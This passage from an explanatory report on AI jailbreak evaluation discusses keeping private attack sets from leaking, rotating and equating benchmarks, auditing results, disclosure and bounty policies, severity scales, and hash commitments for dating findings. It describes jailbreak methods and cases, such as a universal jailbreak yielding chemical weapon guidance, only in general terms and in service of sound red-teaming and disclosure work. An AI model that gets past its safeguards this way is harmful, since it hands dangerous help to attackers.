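A developer that submits a few models a year therefore probably learns about the attacks only slowly from scores alone. It could learn much more if it were able to run the test automatically thousands of times during training. For most evaluators, the more urgent problem is that the developer can read the attacks.

### Testing through the developer's own service

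An evaluator who runs private attacks through a developer's service gives the full text of those attacks to the company that could gain most from knowing them. The developer's classifiers may flag the attacks, its staff may read them, and its next round of training may include them. The attacks are still hidden from the public and from other developers.

This is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. They wanted to control who kept the prompts, and the terms of some closed services may also prohibit this kind of testing. As a result, their findings don't cover most of the leading commercial systems. They chose their models from the catalogue of Together AI, a company that hosts models for customers. This kept the prompts away from the models' developers, but anyone who tests through a hosting company still has to trust that company's handling of data.

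The usual alternative for a closed model is a retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the evaluator's prompts and the model's responses, and not to train on them. The agreement also has to cover safety monitoring, because the developer might otherwise keep the traffic that its classifiers flag, which would include most of the attacks. The evaluator usually can't confirm that the developer has kept its promise.

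Local testing, in which the evaluator runs the model on computers she controls, offers stronger protection because the attacks never reach the developer. This is straightforward for downloadable models, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust her with its weights and classifiers. A neutral company could host the model and the attacks, but both sides would then have to trust it.

If neither option is available, the evaluator can at least look for signs of a leak. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends canaries, which are unique random strings hidden in test material. If a later model can reproduce a canary, its developer probably trained it on that material. However, a classifier trained on the attacks would never reveal the string, because it only outputs a verdict.

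A more direct check is to divide the private attacks at random, send one half in the first round, and send both halves in the second. This resembles the earlier example with 120 published and 80 private attacks, but it measures the effect of testing instead of publication. If, in the second round, the attacks sent in both rounds succeed 20% of the time and those sent only in the second succeed 40% of the time, the developer has probably learned from the first round. With 100 attacks in each half, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. The check also uses up the second half, since the developer has now received those attacks.

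### Replacing attacks on a schedule

Companies that run computerised exams face a similar problem, because candidates remember questions and share them. They limit how many candidates see each question and retire questions that too many people have seen. An evaluator can record which developers have received each attack and how often, and retire it after a fixed number of rounds. If she replaces the oldest quarter of the set each round, no attack stays in use for more than four rounds.

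Retired attacks are still useful for practice. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of a competition, letting participants use the old test set for development. The main drawback is the work of making new attacks as good as the old ones.

Automation can reduce the work of replacing old attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes JBDistill, a system that produces a new benchmark with each run. It applies existing automated attacks to 200 harmful requests, using four small open models as targets, then selects the 500 resulting prompts that succeeded against the most targets. On ten other models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

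Zhang and colleagues then made a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first. The two benchmarks ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, disagreeing on 4 of the 45 possible pairs. This is good evidence that an evaluator can replace every prompt without changing the ranking much. Removing all the Gemma models from the four targets hardly changed the results for other Gemma models, so the benchmark doesn't seem to depend heavily on the model families used to build it.

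The new prompts are still variants of published methods, so a developer can run the same methods and train against the results, much as Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 imitations of a single attack. JBDistill therefore protects against memorising prompts, but not against learning how the methods work. It also doesn't test whether models refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues say that it should not replace red-teaming.

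Choosing the strongest prompts also makes it harder to tell models apart, because nearly every model fails. The benchmark with an 81.8% success rate reliably distinguished 71.1% of model pairs. Choosing prompts more evenly across the harmful requests lowered the success rate to 73.3% but raised the share of distinguishable pairs to 84.4%. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models should probably accept the weaker attacks.

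Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and changes the basket as shopping habits change. They are writing about tests of AI agents that find software vulnerabilities, but the idea also applies to jailbreaks. An evaluator would test with the kinds of attack that people currently use and update the set regularly. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest keeping some stable tasks for comparisons over time, alongside a live set based on recent discoveries.

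The comparison with prices is limited because attackers can switch to whatever still works. Suppose attackers use two kinds of jailbreak equally often, each with a 40% success rate, and the developer completely blocks one. An index with the old weights would fall to 20%, but if all attackers switched to the other kind, they would still succeed 40% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate of the most effective kind of attack as well as the average.

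### Linking an old set to a new one

When the attacks change, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. Maple and colleagues report an average resilience gap of 19.8 points for an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 for the latest one. They warn readers not to take the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Among the three smaller models in the latest version, the gap was about 21 points.

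Suppose an old set of attacks succeeds 40% of the time against model A, and a new set succeeds 45% of the time against a newer model, B. The evaluator has kept an unchanged copy of A, and the new attacks succeed against it 60% of the time. B therefore resists the new attacks better than A does, even though the rise from 40% to 45% makes security seem to have declined.

| Invented attack success rates | Old set | New set |
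|---|---|---|
| Model A, frozen | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | Not tested | 45% |

The new attacks are stronger, and B does 15 points better than A when both are tested on the same attacks. This comparison needs no statistical adjustment, so the evaluator should report it first.

To continue the old series, she has to estimate what B would have scored on the old set. Exam boards call this kind of adjustment equating. The simplest method subtracts the 20 points by which the new set is harder for A, which gives B a score of 25%. This breaks down near zero, since a model with 15% on the new set would get −5%. Another method assumes that the new set changes the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model:

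$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{B,old})=\operatorname{logit}(p_{B,new})-\left[\operatorname{logit}(p_{A,new})-\operatorname{logit}(p_{A,old})\right],$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gives B about 27%. Both estimates are well below A's 40%, so they agree that B is more secure.

The link has its own error, as *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains for educational tests. If each set contains 200 attacks, B's score on the new set has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 25% estimate depends on three such scores, so its standard error is about 6 points. Errors also accumulate if the evaluator uses a different frozen model for each revision. After four such revisions, the standard error of a score converted back to the first set would be about 10.5 points.

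A single frozen model also can't show whether the new set is equally hard for every model, because the new attacks might exploit a weakness that only A has. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines seven AI systems that METR measured on two versions of its time-horizon test. A doubling on one version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold change on the other, so adjusting every system's score by the same amount would have been wrong. It recommends linking versions with a group of systems from different families, chosen to cover the whole range of earlier scores.

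Frozen models can also become too weak to be useful. If every new attack works on A, its 100% score no longer shows how hard the set is. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem with fixed reference questions, which become uninformative when a model is far outside the range of the models used to choose them. The evaluator should add a stronger frozen model before every new attack works on the old one.

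Exam boards often can't give both versions of a test to the same people. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several other designs, including one in which two groups take different tests that share some questions. The shared questions show how much the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores comes from the tests.

This design is risky for jailbreaks because the shared attacks are the ones the developer has had time to patch. In the example, suppose that some old attacks remain in the new set and succeed against B only 10% of the time because its developer patched them. The other attacks succeed 45% of the time, so the evaluator would conclude that they are 35 points harder to resist than the old ones. The real difference, measured on the frozen model, is 20 points. Her estimate would put B at 10% on the old scale instead of 25%.

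A frozen model avoids this problem because it can't learn from the old test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way and compares them to people who take every version of an exam. But attacks that are hard for a frozen downloadable model may not be equally hard for a closed system with classifiers.

### Checking results from a private test

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. An evaluator could make mistakes, choose attacks that favour one company, or change the set after seeing the results. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires researchers to submit their attacks openly so that others can reproduce the results.

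Maple and colleagues reply that independent reviewers can check private evidence without publishing it. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for such reviews. A reviewer can check a random sample of the records instead of repeating the whole test. If 100 randomly chosen records contain no mistakes, the reviewer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3% of all the records are wrong.

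The only such review that Maple and colleagues have reported so far is a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. A reviewer from outside the consortium would be more convincing. The benchmark's authors include a Google DeepMind researcher, and two of the eight models are Google's. There is no sign that this affected the results, but outsiders can't rule it out for themselves.

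An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack set before testing, so that she can later prove she didn't change the attacks after the test. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. An auditor who later sees the attacks can therefore confirm that they are the originals. The hash doesn't show that the attacks were a fair choice, so the auditor still has to examine how the evaluator selected them.

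## What should be published, to whom and when?

The exact text of a jailbreak is the most dangerous thing a finder can publish, and later evaluators can often do without it. They mostly need to know which system the jailbreak worked on, when, how often, and whether the developer already knew about it. People disagree about both the safety of publication and how much anyone learns from a published attack.

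### What an open record adds

JailbreakBench asks for open attack records because other teams can't check a success rate without them. Souly and colleagues could cast doubt on one jailbreak's reported success rate because its inventors had published the method. If the model's responses are also published, others can score them again later with a stricter judge. But reproduction works only while the system stays the same. When an attack fails a year later, its inventors may have exaggerated its success, or the developer may have patched the system.

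Publication can also push a developer to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A researcher who has promised never to publish has little leverage over a developer that responds this way. But publication doesn't guarantee a fix, since DeepSeek failed against an old jailbreak that was already public.

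Customers and policymakers also need to hear about failures, but they rarely need the prompt. They need to know only which model gave dangerous help, on what date, and under what general kind of attack.

A 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, argues that most new jailbreak papers teach very little. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Researchers already know that role-play and encodings can defeat safeguards, so another fictional scenario that succeeds 5% more often reveals no new weakness. The essay also argues that a small change that gets an old attack past a patch adds little, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place.

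The essay reports colleagues' objections that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, and that minor papers train people who may later make a breakthrough. Some colleagues also thought that systems were becoming more robust. The author agreed that they were in practice, but credited this mainly to the many extra components of closed commercial systems, which are hard for outsiders to study.

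The essay is persuasive about what conferences should accept, but less so about tracking a product over time. A slightly altered attack that gets past a patch may teach a scientist nothing new, but it shows an evaluator that the developer's patch was narrow. A dated entry in a public log could record that result without including the text of the attack.

### Misuse and spoiled tests

The strongest reason for restraint is that attackers can copy a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks to get help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not that a published one caused a particular attack.

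Publishing a jailbreak also spoils it as a test, but reporting it privately to one developer can do more damage to comparisons, because that developer gets a head start on patching it. If the finder tells every affected developer and they all patch the jailbreak, the test no longer distinguishes them, but at least it doesn't favour any of them. Evaluators therefore have their own reason to want finders to notify all affected developers at the same time.

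### What confidentiality leaves out

Bounty programmes for jailbreaks keep many failures out of the public record. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement covers even jailbreaks that have been fixed, and OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

In a hypothetical case, researchers find ten universal jailbreaks in a company's models in 2025 and publish them all. In 2026 the company opens a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers again find ten, but they report seven through the programme and publish only three. Someone who plots public discoveries over time will see a 70% fall and may conclude that jailbreaks are running out, although only the disclosure rules have changed. The three published jailbreaks may not be typical either. If the best researchers take the bounties, the public will mostly see the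 work of less skilled ones, and the models will look harder to break than they are.

Companies release some of these results. Anthropic, for example, published the number of reports from one of its bounty programmes. But the company decides what to release, and it also grades the reports, often with a rubric that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has a reason to grade leniently, because it wants to say that its model withstood outside testing. A developer may also be reluctant to acknowledge a report because a written record could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

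The agreements do address a real danger before a jailbreak is fixed. Even after a patch, variants can survive, as Peng and colleagues found, and the original may still work on other companies' models. These risks are a good reason to withhold the jailbreak's text for longer, but they don't justify hiding that it existed.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that 9 allow public disclosure, including one run by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. These rules are more permissive than the ones Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, but the two accounts probably cover different programmes. The Anthropic and OpenAI forms that the survey lists as allowing disclosure are for vulnerabilities, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bounties for jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction.

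Anthropic has since shown that a developer can accept jailbreak reports on more open terms. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order, and want the same terms for other dangers. But the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has warned that finders may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no well-paid legitimate alternative.

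### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google's policy is almost the opposite of the weapons bounties' policy. It lets researchers publish what they report but does not pay for jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, states the company's position on disclosure as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who want a reward must still give Google reasonable time to fix a problem.

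Google gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and staff would struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible. Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways of sorting and assessing them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still excluded jailbreaks when it opened a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025, but encouraged people to report them by other means.

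Duplicates are a real problem, as anyone who tries to count jailbreaks discovers. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker, because a chemical weapon would harm people other than the person who typed the request. An endless supply of jailbreaks would be a reason not to pay for each one, but Google could still provide an address where researchers can describe a dangerous method and get an answer.

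Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Both claims can be true, because Peng and colleagues' quick patches blocked most variants of a known attack, but nobody has found a quick patch for attacks of an unknown kind.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting tools inside Google's product, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for legal complaints. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works, and neither guarantees a response.

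### Embargoes and a clearing house

Software security has a long-standing compromise between silence and immediate publication. The person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and accepts an embargo, usually of a few months, while the maker prepares a fix. The finder can tell other affected companies during the embargo and publish when it ends. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received such reports, coordinated fixes with the affected companies and published advisories.

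Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to handle reports of AI jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, grade them against a common rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks were found in each model, how severe they were and how long each fix took. Until such a body exists, they ask developers to publish their grading rubrics and limit non-disclosure agreements to prompts and harmful outputs. Both look for jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so they have an interest in better terms for testers.

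The published totals would largely fill the gap that bounties leave in the record, though readers would still need to know how many people were searching for jailbreaks. A fixed embargo suits hosted models better than downloadable ones. With a downloadable model, waiting gives the developer time to protect its own service and next release, but existing copies stay vulnerable after the embargo ends.

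CNAS would give more of this work to the government, through a process for CAISI and the National Security Agency that includes authorising public disclosure. Those agencies can handle secret material and act quickly in an emergency. But the government was a party to the dispute over Fable 5, and the agencies could also refuse to authorise disclosure, which might recreate the gaps that bounties leave.

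FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, produces flaw reports in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The person reporting a flaw answers as few as six required questions, or up to 30 for a fuller report. The tool then suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. When they released the demo on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

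Researchers can report jailbreaks to CERT/CC, whose experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they can also issue CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software vulnerabilities. These would help different evaluators confirm that they had tested the same jailbreak, although someone would still have to decide whether a reworded version needs a new identifier.

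Any central collection of unpatched jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports. A clearing house would have to store them, at least until the embargo ended.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

People also need some way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has four axes:

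- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target, task or attack the jailbreak works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the result, but they can raise it at their discretion, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

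Publication raises a jailbreak's score on the discoverability axis, which is highest for public jailbreaks and zero for those a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Posting a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. CNAS proposes a similar axis, called diffusion, which also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt.

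Capability gain can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have had a high capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. Every vulnerability scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak with the same result today would score zero and rank as CJS-0.

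The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company worked on the new version.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
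|---|---|---|
| What reviewers score | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| How the scores combine | One total, converted into five levels | Separate ratings for severity and likelihood, then a combined rating from low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
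| What earns zero for discovery | Months of specialist work, or confidentiality | Very high computing costs, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |

The last difference matters most for disclosure. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's lowest score depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find, not on whether its finder has kept quiet. This seems the better rule, because other people can find an easy jailbreak even if the first finder keeps quiet. Publishing a technique still raises the score to the maximum if anyone can then look it up.

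The Forum's baseline also moves as other tools improve, so a jailbreak rated zero for capability gain in 2028 might have scored higher in 2026. A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of robustness over time. A developer could report fewer critical jailbreaks each year only because freely available models had caught up with its own. Evaluators who want to use old ratings should keep the four separate scores and a list of the tools reviewers compared each jailbreak with.

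The framework is still provisional. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework also covers only cybersecurity, so jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons still have no common scale of this kind.

### What a finding has to record

A jailbreak report can contain enough detail for the developer to fix the problem but too little for an evaluator to use a year later. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect the model's name but not its exact version or how the user accessed it. The access route matters because the same model may behave differently on the company's website, through its API and inside another company's product. Only two of the 12 systems record whether the finder has already made the flaw public.

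The following invented record contains the minimum for a finding that others can interpret later.

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version 2.1, on the public website with default settings |
| Safeguards | Classifiers on requests and responses, versions unknown; developer announced an update on 2 March |
| Date of test | 9 March 2026 |
| Result | Success on 58 of 72 cyber requests |
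| Number of tries | Up to 5 per request |
| Judge | Named program and version; two people checked every success |
| Who knew, and when | Finder's team from 4 March; developer from 11 March; public from 20 June |
| Patch status | Developer announced a patch on 25 March; retest on 27 March succeeded on 1 of 72 |

The last two rows show that the developer had known about the attack for two weeks and had patched it two days before the retest. Without them, a reader might take the fall from 58 to 1 as a large gain in robustness. The row on safeguards is incomplete because outsiders often can't see which version of a classifier is running. The finder should say so instead of leaving the row blank, and the developer can fill in the version later.

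Others also need to know the number of tries to confirm the result. Google's staff complained that they couldn't tell whether a reported problem was false or happened about once in a hundred attempts. A hundred failures in a row would not settle the question, because by the rule of three, staff would need about 300 to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. They can plan for this if a report gives the count, such as "1 success in 120 tries", rather than only a video of the success.

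None of these rows contains the attack or the harmful output, so a finder can publish them much earlier than the prompt. Before a patch, however, attackers can learn even from this record that a particular model is worth trying. The finder may therefore want to keep the record private during the embargo but be able to prove later that it existed.

### Proving a date without revealing the finding

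A cryptographic hash, which evaluators can also use to show that an attack set is unchanged, makes this possible. The finder puts the record and the text of the jailbreak in one file, $m$, adds a long random string, $r$, and calculates

$$h=H(r\,\|\,m),$$

where $H$ is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ means that one follows the other. The resulting code reveals nothing useful about the file. The finder publishes the code straight away and keeps the file and the random string secret. When the embargo ends, the finder gives both to a reviewer, or to everyone if the jailbreak is safe to publish. Anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same code.

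A dishonest finder might want two files with the same SHA-256 code, so that they could decide later which one to reveal. Finding such a pair would take around $2^{128}$ attempts, far beyond any existing computer. The random string prevents others from guessing what the file contains. Without it, someone who suspected that the file contained a well-known jailbreak and a standard form could compute the codes of likely versions until one matched.

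The date has to come from someone the finder doesn't control, because people can backdate posts on their own websites. A timestamping service or a coordinator such as CERT/CC could record when it received the code. FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports, so a finder who only downloads one could hash the downloaded file to create a dated record.

A hash proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that the jailbreak worked or that the finder discovered it first. It also allows selective reporting. If someone posts 20 hashes, each for an untested claim with a 5% chance of being true, there is a 64% chance that at least one claim is true, and that person could reveal only the successful ones. Finders should therefore number their hashes and later account for all of them, including those for attacks that failed.

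The code also can't show what the developer knew. For that, the finder needs to send the developer the file and the random string and get a dated receipt that quotes the code. Either side could then use the receipt to prove exactly what the developer had received before it made the patch.
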